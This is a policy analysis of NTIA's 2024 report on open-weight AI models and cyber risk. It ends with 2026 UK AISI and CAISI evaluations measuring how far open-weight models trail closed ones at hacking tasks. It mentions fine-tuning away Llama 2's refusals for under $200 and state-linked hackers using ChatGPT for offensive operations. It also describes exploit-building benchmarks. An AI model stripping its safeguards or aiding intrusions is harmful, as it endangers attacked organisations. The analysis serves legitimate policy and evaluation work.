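NTIA based its view that the risk varies between attackers on a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber threats. In the passages NTIA quotes, the NCSC expected vulnerability discovery and exploitation to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. It expected any uplift from AI to be limited, and thought it would very likely go to attackers who were already capable. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that shortages of skill, time and money would matter less as better models spread.

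Those passages are good support for NTIA's statement that the risk is uneven, but they are about AI in general, and none of them separates open weights from closed ones. The expert agency's forecast is useful evidence, but NTIA could not determine from it how much of the uplift would come from publishing weights.

The claim about phishing has the same problem. NTIA wrote that the marginal uplift from widely available weights might be greatest for phishing, and cited three pages of the NCSC assessment without quoting them. Showing that open weights matter for phishing would require comparing them with closed models, which will often write a scam email too because a request for a polite message from the IT department looks harmless.

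Kapoor and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. They reviewed a 2023 study of spear-phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person, and found no analysis of whether emails from open-weight models would get past existing protections. They note that filters in email services and operating systems can catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. Voice cloning may be harder to defend against, since a phone call doesn't pass through an email filter, but NTIA did not compare open and closed tools for voice cloning either. Phishing may well have been the largest near-term risk, but the report doesn't establish that it was.

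NTIA's only example of criminals using an open-weight model in a cyberattack came from the security company CrowdStrike, as reported in a February 2024 ZDNet article. In the main text, NTIA wrote that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials. In a footnote citing the same article, it wrote that Llama 2 "has already helped" attackers design tools for this purpose. NTIA does not explain why the footnote uses stronger wording.

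Even if the confident version is right, the case shows only that criminals used an open-weight model, not that they needed one. NTIA does not say what Llama 2 contributed, or whether the attackers could have got the same help from ChatGPT or an existing script. The case is weak evidence against the idea that hackers would not bother with open-weight models, since at least one group apparently used one.

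NTIA reports that it costs less than $200 to fine-tune away the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B while keeping its performance. The figure comes from a 2023 paper, and *BadLlama*, as the paper is titled, does not describe the method. If the figure is right, refusal training on a model whose weights are public is a very weak barrier to anyone with modest technical skill.

But Llama 2-Chat 13B was also one of the models that scored zero in both Illinois experiments. Fang and colleagues blamed the open-weight models' failures largely on poor tool use and planning, so spending $200 to remove this model's refusals would probably not have made it capable of hacking. In early 2024, lack of ability protected the public more than safeguards did. That protection disappears as models improve, and if refusals can be removed for $200, safeguards would probably do little to replace it.

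Using a six-step analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk, but only for automated vulnerability detection. They called the analysis preliminary and said that malware needed a separate one. They also complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. At the time, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open-weight models, although sellers on the dark web advertised tools that they said could do something similar.

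In a small demonstration in their paper, they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B the same piece of code, which contained a recently reported flaw, and both models spotted it. Llama 2, the open-weight model, added nothing because a closed model could do the same job, whereas the open-weight models in the Illinois experiments added nothing because they could not do the job. A government should treat these situations differently, because better open-weight models would change the Illinois result, while the result for spotting flaws would change only if closed developers started to block such requests or fell behind.

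NTIA cites this paper for the availability of free tools and for hackers' reluctance, but leaves the paper's finding of low risk out of the cyber passage. NTIA was right to be more cautious, calling the risk "unclear" rather than "low", because it was judging a much wider range of attacks.

### How open weights could help defenders

NTIA's best argument that widely available weights benefit cyber defence is that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. In security work, that data includes records of activity on a company's network, which can reveal customers' details and the layout of the company's systems. Users need the weights to get this benefit, so it meets NTIA's test for a marginal benefit. With a closed model, the customer has to trust the provider's security as well as its own, even if the provider promises confidentiality.

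Defenders can also adapt an open-weight model to a narrow task and quantize it so that it costs less to run. This matters for constant monitoring, which may involve far more data than a company could afford to send to a large commercial model. NTIA's example is Security-BERT, a small model that detects threats to internet-connected devices while protecting data privacy.

NTIA partly admits a flaw in this example, which is that Security-BERT is too small to be a dual-use foundation model. NTIA says that the model's abilities may indicate what larger models could do, but under NTIA's conditions, a benefit that smaller models provide equally well does not count as marginal. A restriction on models above 10 billion parameters would also not affect Security-BERT. The example shows that specialised open models are useful to defenders, but not that defenders need large ones.

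NTIA's broadest argument is that the skills used to attack software also help defend it, because owners can use them to find and fix flaws before criminals find them. It cites the vulnerability scanning that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy. These sources show that finding flaws early is important, but not that open-weight models were good at it.

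The Illinois results suggest that in 2024 this benefit was still mostly in the future. GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws in real software without a description, which is the ability a defender would most want. It was good at exploiting publicly known flaws, but the main defence against those is to install the patch. An agent that shows a hospital that its systems are exposed may persuade it to patch them sooner, but the hospital still has to install the patches.

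According to Kapoor and colleagues, defenders have one lasting advantage over attackers, which is better access to their own systems. Defenders can use models to monitor running software for signs of an attack, and Google already used language models in its VirusTotal service to explain what a suspicious file does. But Kapoor and colleagues argue that this advantage holds whether the model is open or closed. It is therefore a reason for optimism about AI in security generally, but only partly a reason to publish weights.

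NTIA also wanted defenders to be able to practise against realistic attackers. In adversary emulation, a security team copies a known attacker's methods to see whether an organisation would notice and cope. If foreign governments' hackers use models with offensive skills, the teams imitating them need lawful access to similar models. A closed model might refuse to write the attack code the exercise needs, and an open-weight model would not have to. But closed developers could also give vetted security teams a less restricted version, so this benefit depends on whether they do.

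NTIA noted, however, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. Its summary of risks and benefits asked whether open weights help attackers more than they help research into cyber defence, but did not answer. The evidence could not have settled the question, because the report cited experiments on attack and examples of defence but no study that measured both on the same systems.

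### CISA's comment

A company that builds an open-weight model into its software may also unintentionally introduce a new vulnerability. NTIA thought this was easier to prevent than deliberate misuse because the company using the model also wants to prevent it. It recommended that developers of both open and closed models follow CISA's "Secure by Design" guidance and build in security from the start.

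This reasoning came from CISA's comment to NTIA in May 2024. In the parts NTIA quotes, CISA distinguishes harms that a model's deployers don't want, such as a vulnerability in a model a power company uses. Creators and deployers can reduce these harms by building protections into the model. CISA added that responsibly developed open models are likely, on the whole, to be less susceptible to "harms and misuse" than models the public cannot audit.

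The claim is convincing for accidental flaws, because outsiders who examine a model may find problems that its developer missed, as often happens with open-source software. It is much less convincing for misuse, because an outside audit can't stop a criminal from removing the model's refusals. CISA's condition that the model be "responsibly developed" also excludes some of the worst cases. The comment still carries some weight, because it shows that the main US agency for civilian cyber defence saw security advantages in openness.

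### State-linked hackers who used ChatGPT

OpenAI told NTIA in a comment that it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist offensive cyber operations. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if it had published the weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

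OpenAI's comment is direct evidence for a real advantage of closed models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the argument, but the reasoning is sound. The part that NTIA quotes leaves out how much the models helped the hackers. The comment also cannot show how many other groups OpenAI missed, or whether the ones it caught moved to another model.

In its chapter on geopolitics, NTIA inferred from these hackers' use of closed models that adversaries might use them even when open models are available. If so, restricting open weights would hinder adversaries less than one might expect.

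The inference is partly reasonable. Hackers, like everyone else, may prefer a convenient service to running their own model. Their use of GPT-3.5-Turbo supports this slightly, because Stability AI, a developer of open models, told NTIA that Llama 2 70B already rivalled GPT-3.5. But the hackers who used GPT-4 had an obvious reason to choose it, since it was far better at hacking than any open-weight model in the Illinois experiments. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of what they would do once an open-weight model was as good, especially after OpenAI had shown that it could find and block them.

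OpenAI can see hackers who use its models, but a developer that publishes weights usually cannot see who runs them or why. Reports of state-linked hackers will therefore feature closed models more often, even if these groups use open ones just as much.

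## Why did the report recommend monitoring instead of restriction?

NTIA recommended monitoring because restriction would have sacrificed real benefits to prevent harms that nobody had yet shown. Monitoring also left the government free to restrict later models.

This reasoning works only if officials learn of a danger before someone publishes a model that poses it, because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA proposed watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, for early warning. That could work, but the government would have to test models and respond quickly, and NTIA admitted that it could not yet do so for many risks.

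### The options NTIA compared

In the *Policy Approaches* chapter, NTIA weighs three options for the government: restrict the availability of weights, monitor models and stay ready to act, or accept or even promote openness.

Restriction could mean banning the publication of certain weights, controlling their export, licensing the companies that receive them, or making developers release models in stages. Supporters argue that it would stop criminals and hostile governments from adapting powerful models for harmful purposes. NTIA gives the example of biological weapons but none involving hacking.

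Several of the drawbacks of restriction apply to cyber risk. Restrictions could slow research into making models more secure. They might also push investment and talent into countries with looser rules, which could strengthen adversaries and leave the US with less say over who gets the weights. A badly drawn restriction could miss dangerous models. NTIA points out that people make AI-generated abusive images with models far below its minimum of 10 billion parameters, so a rule for large models would not cover those models. Such a rule could likewise miss a small model that became good at hacking.

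To monitor the risks, the government would need information about closed models as well as open ones, and agencies with expertise in cybersecurity would have to share what they know. It would also need to store the results securely, especially for cyber risk, because a detailed record of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. The main advantage of monitoring is that it gives the government time to hire staff and learn while the public keeps the benefits of open models. The main disadvantage is the cost to the government and to the companies that have to supply information. NTIA warned that monitoring done badly could use up public money without reducing the risks much.

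The government could instead leave developers alone, or promote open models through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and let more researchers examine models for security problems. But NTIA thought the government would then find it harder to understand the risks or prepare for them. If a model created a new cybersecurity threat, anyone from a foreign government to an amateur could use the model.

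NTIA says the government might have to spend more on cyber defence if it chose either monitoring or openness. The report doesn't list this cost under restriction, so NTIA seems to have accepted that restriction might prevent some attacks.

NTIA chose monitoring but also accepted a small part of the case for openness. The report's *Recommendations* chapter suggests subsidies for open models and more research into how they could benefit people.

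### The argument in steps

NTIA doesn't number the steps of its argument, but they amount to this:

1. The evidence available in July 2024 did not show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be.
2. Restrictions would give up the benefits of open models and make it harder to gather the missing evidence.
3. If other countries that can build such models let developers publish them, the risks will remain whatever the US does.
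4. Monitoring keeps the option of restricting future models, and gives the government time to learn when it should.
5. The government should therefore monitor the risks and not restrict weights for now.

The report's claim that the evidence was inconclusive, both for and against restriction, is well supported for cyber risk. The open-weight models in the Illinois experiments had failed every hacking task, but those experiments could not show what later models would do. The case for monitoring therefore depends mostly on the other steps in the report's argument.

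Restriction would keep researchers from gathering some evidence, but not all of it. Some questions can be answered only if the weights are published, such as what thousands of users will turn a model into after a year of fine-tuning. But the government could learn a great deal about a model's hacking ability by giving the weights to a few vetted laboratories. Models that were already public would also remain available for study. A ban on all open weights would seriously damage research, while a limit on only the few most capable models would do much less damage. NTIA accepted that targeted restrictions might do less harm than broad ones.

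Companies and think tanks had made the argument about other countries during the consultation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Axios (2024) that if the US held back from open models, "that vacuum will be filled by somebody". The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared open models to encryption, another technology with both civilian and military uses, and argued that restrictions would not reduce the risks and would make the US less competitive. Meta published open models and so had an interest in avoiding restrictions, but the argument has some merit, since Mistral in France, for example, was already publishing weights.

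However, NTIA's own chapter on geopolitics weakens this step. NTIA wrote there that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including "countries of concern". If so, American restrictions in 2024 would at least have delayed the best open models until foreign developers caught up. A delay helps cybersecurity because defenders can use it to find and patch flaws. NTIA's argument about other countries would get stronger as their developers improved.

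Monitoring keeps the option to restrict a model only until that model is published, since NTIA accepts that release cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model that can break into company networks, the government can still restrict the next such model, but attackers already have the first. This is a problem for a policy of waiting for evidence, because NTIA also concedes that the evidence might appear only after release.

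### The policymaking runway

NTIA's warning that evidence may come late applies to the release of any model, "closed or open". Its solution relies on the time between leading closed models gaining a new ability and open-weight models gaining it, which it calls the "policymaking runway". If the evidence first comes from a closed model, the government may still have time to act before an open-weight model can do the same thing.

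Suppose testers discover, perhaps before a closed model goes on sale, that it can break into a company's network without human help. Officials then know that an open-weight model will probably have the same ability before long. They can use the time until then to restrict such models, strengthen defences, or both.

For a restriction to work, the government has to bring it into force before open-weight models match the closed model that raised the concern. In a hypothetical example, open-weight models catch up after 12 months. Testers take three months to establish what the closed model can do, officials take four months to decide on a restriction, and bringing it into force takes another six. The restriction arrives after 13 months, one month too late. If open-weight models caught up in six months, it would be seven months too late. The government can save time by testing closed models before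 release and drafting rules in advance, which is a good reason to build the capacity to act before an emergency.

NTIA didn't say how much lead time the government would need. It expected open models to show similar behaviour to closed ones "within months or years", but monitoring is much more likely to work if the lag is years. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) suggested that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag. But major open-weight releases have narrowed the gap since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

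Even a long delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones helps only if closed models give a reliable warning. Testers could miss an ability, or a developer could keep quiet about it. An open-weight model might also gain an ability first, for instance because someone fine-tuned it on a large collection of real attacks, a use NTIA thought plausible. NTIA did say that closed models should not be the only early warning. If someone stole or leaked a closed model's weights, the delay for that model could end immediately.

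The closed model used as a warning is also part of NTIA's baseline for judging the open one. Evidence that the closed model can hack is therefore not enough to justify restricting open weights. Officials also need to know how well the closed model's safeguards work.

### Collecting and evaluating evidence

NTIA divided the government's job into three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the evidence calls for it.

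Much of the evidence gathering would involve closed models. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of these models and to require audits where it had the authority, especially for those more capable than the best open models. It expected the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, to test leading models before and after release. NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models, and the government to fund research into risks that included cybersecurity.

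NTIA also recommended that the government decide which open-weight models should be tested before release, and publish as much of the results as possible. This is one of the most useful proposals in the report, because it would produce evidence about a model before its weights were public. But NTIA didn't say whether testing would be compulsory or what would happen if the tests showed that a model was dangerous, so a developer could learn that its model was good at hacking and release it anyway.

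The government would also keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose:

- one or more indicators, which are measurements that give early warning;
- a threshold for each indicator, at which the government should consider acting;
- a set of possible responses.

An indicator can be technical, such as how well an AI agent can manipulate systems outside the model, or social, such as how many people have adopted a product. NTIA thought officials should decide in advance what would worry them and what they might do about it.

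In the evaluation step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and estimate the length of the runway. They would also have to keep revising which models they monitored. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including the computing power used in training, the quality of the training data, the number of people using a model, and its measured performance on specific tasks. Measured performance seems the most relevant to cyber risk, since a model's size is a poor guide to whether it can hack.

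NTIA notes in a footnote that falling costs can be a reason either to broaden or to narrow such definitions. If a small model can now do what only a large one could do before, the government might want to lower the size threshold to include it. But if thousands of people can afford to train such a model, a rule that covers all of them may be impossible to enforce. NTIA doesn't resolve this conflict, which may have no general solution.

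### When the government should act, and how

NTIA said the government should consider intervening only once the indicators cross their thresholds and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which welcomed the report, called this a "relatively high standard". Under it, the government would not intervene if an open-weight model seemed likely to do slightly more harm than good.

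A high standard of evidence makes sense for a ban, because bans are burdensome and the estimates are uncertain, but it makes less sense for milder measures. NTIA's wording applies the standard to every intervention, including better email filters, and it would be strange to wait for overwhelming evidence before improving those. A lower standard for short delays would also have suited NTIA's own reasoning better, because a delay is temporary but a release is permanent.

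NTIA also gave no method for comparing risks with benefits. Officials might have to weigh a model's help to small companies writing software against its help to criminals breaking into hospitals. These are very different things, so two officials could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold for restriction had been met.

The restrictions NTIA describes vary widely in severity. At the extreme, the government could stop a developer from offering a model to the public at all, even through an API. It could instead allow access through the developer's service but forbid publishing the weights. It could also require websites that host models to keep certain weights off their platforms. NTIA said that restrictions on access would substantially burden people who build and use open models, and should require significant evidence of risk.

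Export control law, the only existing authority NTIA named, normally governs what leaves the country. But anyone abroad can download weights from a public website, so a rule against exporting certain weights would, in practice, also stop developers from publishing them in the United States.

Restricting the release of model weights would invite a challenge under the First Amendment. One commenter, G.S. Hans, told NTIA that AI companies might rely on *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about export limits on encryption code. NTIA also cited an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights. In NTIA's view, restrictions would face fewer legal challenges if they were based on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control. The same reasoning might apply to a restriction based on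 a model's demonstrated ability to hack, though NTIA doesn't discuss that case.

NTIA thought the government could often reduce risk most effectively "downstream of the model weights", meaning at the points where a model's output could do harm. For cyber risk, its clearest example is a better filter for spear-phishing emails. NTIA also recommended making vulnerable systems more resilient in general.

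This preference is well founded for phishing, since email filters work regardless of which model wrote the message. Automated hacking is harder to deal with downstream, because thousands of hospitals, companies and local governments would each have to patch their own systems in time. Downstream measures are worth having either way, but they can't fully replace restriction if a model makes attacks much faster.

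### The template in the appendix

NTIA's *Appendix* contains a worked example of how indicators could lead to decisions. The example concerns the risk that AI helps someone within the US build and use a weapon, not the risk of cyber attacks. NTIA stressed that it was illustrating a process, not proposing the thresholds in the example.

The example has two indicators. The first is how much specialised knowledge a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, ranging from a doctorate down to what an average adult knows. The second is how hard the materials are to get, ranging from those sold by heavily regulated suppliers to those sold in a local shop. Experts would estimate the first largely by red-teaming both open and closed models, which means trying to get dangerous help from them to see how much they provide.

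The possible responses have numbers:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API with certain kinds of data.

A grid then shows which responses an agency might consider:

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
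|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cell for a master's degree and light regulation covers the case where tests have shown that a person with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with a model's help, using materials whose sellers only have to keep track of purchases. The agency would then consider restricting either the relevant models or the materials. If only a person with a doctorate could build the weapon, the grid gives 0 and the agency would do nothing. It would also do nothing if a master's degree were enough but sellers and buyers already needed licences.

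The grid is a sensible way to plan, because officials can debate the contents of each cell before a dangerous model exists. It also treats restricting weights as one option among several. But it leaves out a model's benefits, even though NTIA's standard for action depends on them. NTIA also says it "may or may not" recommend the responses in a cell, so crossing a threshold doesn't commit anyone to act.

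The example is also hard to apply to hacking. Half of it depends on access to physical materials, but a hacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection. NTIA gave no similar example for cyber risk, so the report has no example thresholds for one of the two public safety risks it covers.

### How people received the report

O'Brien quoted Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, as saying that there had been a "strong narrative" a year earlier about AI systems becoming too powerful, and that the report took a more balanced view. On the day of publication, FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* described the report as inconclusive on whether restrictions were needed.

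Groups that favoured open models were pleased. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi welcomed the report's focus on marginal risk. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, said that many of the supposed reasons for restriction lacked concrete evidence. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported similar praise from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Jenn Taylor Hodges of Mozilla. All four groups had sent comments to NTIA, so their approval mostly shows that NTIA had listened to them.

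Garcia's point is fair as far as it goes. In cyber risk, though, evidence was scarce partly because few people had run the experiments.

The opposing view appeared mainly in the consultation that preceded the report. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive. Anthony Barrett, whose comment NTIA quotes in a footnote, wanted developers to restrict access at first and publish the weights only once there was enough confidence that they could manage the risks, including misuse.

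NTIA's approach requires the government to show that a model is dangerous before restricting its weights, while Barrett's requires the developer to show that the risks are under control before publishing the weights. For hacking, Barrett's rule would probably have delayed few models in early 2024, since a developer could have pointed to test results like the zero scores in Illinois. It would matter much more once open-weight models became good at hacking, when a mistake would do the most harm. The drawback is that universities and small companies may not be able to afford the testing, and a vague standard such as "enough confidence" could turn into a ban.

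A later article in Tech Policy Press argued that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can also ban dangerous models that fail them, including open-weight ones. It quoted the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes. That is a strong objection to banning a model after its release, but not to reviewing it beforehand, when only the developer has copies.

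Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024) that NTIA's policy was more than "wait and see" because the agency had called for investment in the staff and systems that monitoring requires. Venzke also preferred rules against harmful uses to restrictions on publishing weights.

How well monitoring works depends on how much the government invests in it. NTIA wrote that the government "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, and made building that capacity a large part of its advice. But its recommendations set no budget or deadline. Without monitoring, the policy would in practice be the hands-off approach that NTIA had declined to recommend. Restriction would also have required staff who could test models and decide which ones to restrict.

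## How far do open-weight models now trail closed ones in cyber capability?

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones in cyber capability, depending on the model, the kind of task and the date testers count from.

In the Illinois experiments of early 2024, the open-weight models failed every hacking task. By October 2026, researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. But the best closed models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026, so an open-weight model can be only a few months behind them and still be much worse at breaking into computers.

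### What the UK tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models' cyber skills since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June.

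AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience. Another 25 call for one to three years of such experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.)

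AISI then looked for closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To complete the attack, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out 32 steps in order without human help. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

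GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek therefore trailed by at least seven months on this test, and probably more, although AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months for the two models.

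AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In 2026 it used the same 70 tasks, out of its current 96, so that it could compare results with older models. The lag has probably narrowed, but the new figure is based on only two open-weight models.

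In AISI's tests, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

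Low prices help an attacker mainly by allowing more attempts. One Opus run costs about as much as 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the extra runs are little use if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### What CAISI measured, and how its scale works

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's result on its short tasks.

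CAISI relied mainly on two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 milestones range from making V8 crash to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. CTF-Archive consists of difficult puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program.

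| Model | ExploitBench, % of milestones | CTF-Archive, % of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | no score | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI combines results like these into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model's chance of success, p, is

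p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). Under this formula, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on their difference in ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI converts ability into points so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, and a lead of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400).

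A 200-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 3.2 to 1, so it succeeds in 3.2 of every 4.2 attempts, or about 76% of the time. The same lead would raise a 5% success rate to about 14%, and a 90% rate to about 97%.

A 200-point difference roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that it makes a model three times more likely to solve the task, but this confuses odds with probability. A 50% probability can't triple, because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

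Using a single score also means assuming that one kind of ability explains all the results. In the table, GPT-5.5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on puzzles but clearly lower on building exploits. An attacker who needs an exploit for Chrome would care only about the exploit-building result.

### Why DeepSeek's lag is five months in one report and eight in another

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, while AISI's estimate from short tasks was five months. The estimates differ mainly because CAISI's covers more than hacking. It combines nine tests in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. According to Digital Today, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier, in August 2025.

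The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own technical report made the model look competitive with leading US models, but CAISI found that it did worse on some tests DeepSeek had not reported, including a private set of reasoning puzzles, a private software test and CTF-Archive. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

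CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's lag at six months overall but four months in cyber. The estimate can therefore vary by a couple of months depending on the subject, even when the same people do the testing.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
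| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, network attack | none (below Sonnet 4.5) | at least 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

AISI's network attack gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a lag close to CAISI's eight months. The two institutes disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

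### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best closed models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models, average |
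|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The second row matters most to a defender because it covers arbitrary code execution, which means running any code on the target. This is the most severe outcome on ExploitBench because it lets an attacker take the target over. Kimi K3 made progress towards it on many flaws but never achieved it.

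Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps overstates how much of the work it did because, as TechInformed noted, the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. That test covers a single piece of software, so a model might do better or worse against other targets.

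Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on these cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, might explain the difference. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its model's answers would contain few hacking examples to learn from. The theory is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the filters on closed models slow open-weight rivals as well as criminals, but only until a developer finds another way to teach a model hacking.

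### Lag, gap and level

People often use three different quantities as if they were the same:

- The **lag** is how many months open-weight models take to match a closed model.
- The **gap** is the difference in ability between the best open and closed models on a given date.
- The **level** is what the best open-weight model can do, regardless of how good closed models are.

The gap in capability between open-weight and closed models can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. Suppose closed models gain 40 points a month on CAISI's scale and open-weight models are eight months behind. The gap is 8 × 40 = 320 points. If closed models later gain 100 points a month and the lag falls to five months, the gap becomes 5 × 100 = 500 points.

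On a task that the open-weight model solves 20% of the time, a closed model succeeds about 61% of the time with a 320-point lead and about 82% of the time with a 500-point lead. Open-weight models appear to be catching up if measured only by the lag, but falling behind if measured only by the gap. The open-weight model's level of capability has also risen, and it can attack systems that it couldn't attack before.

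Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, which means that one release widened the gap by about seven months of normal progress.

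The lag did not change on the day of that release, because open-weight models still matched the same older closed models. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it was four months behind closed models on AISI's short tasks, a shorter lag than in 2025. But on ExploitBench it scored 21%, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. AISI published no comparable scores for its 2025 tests, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the gap in scores had grown.

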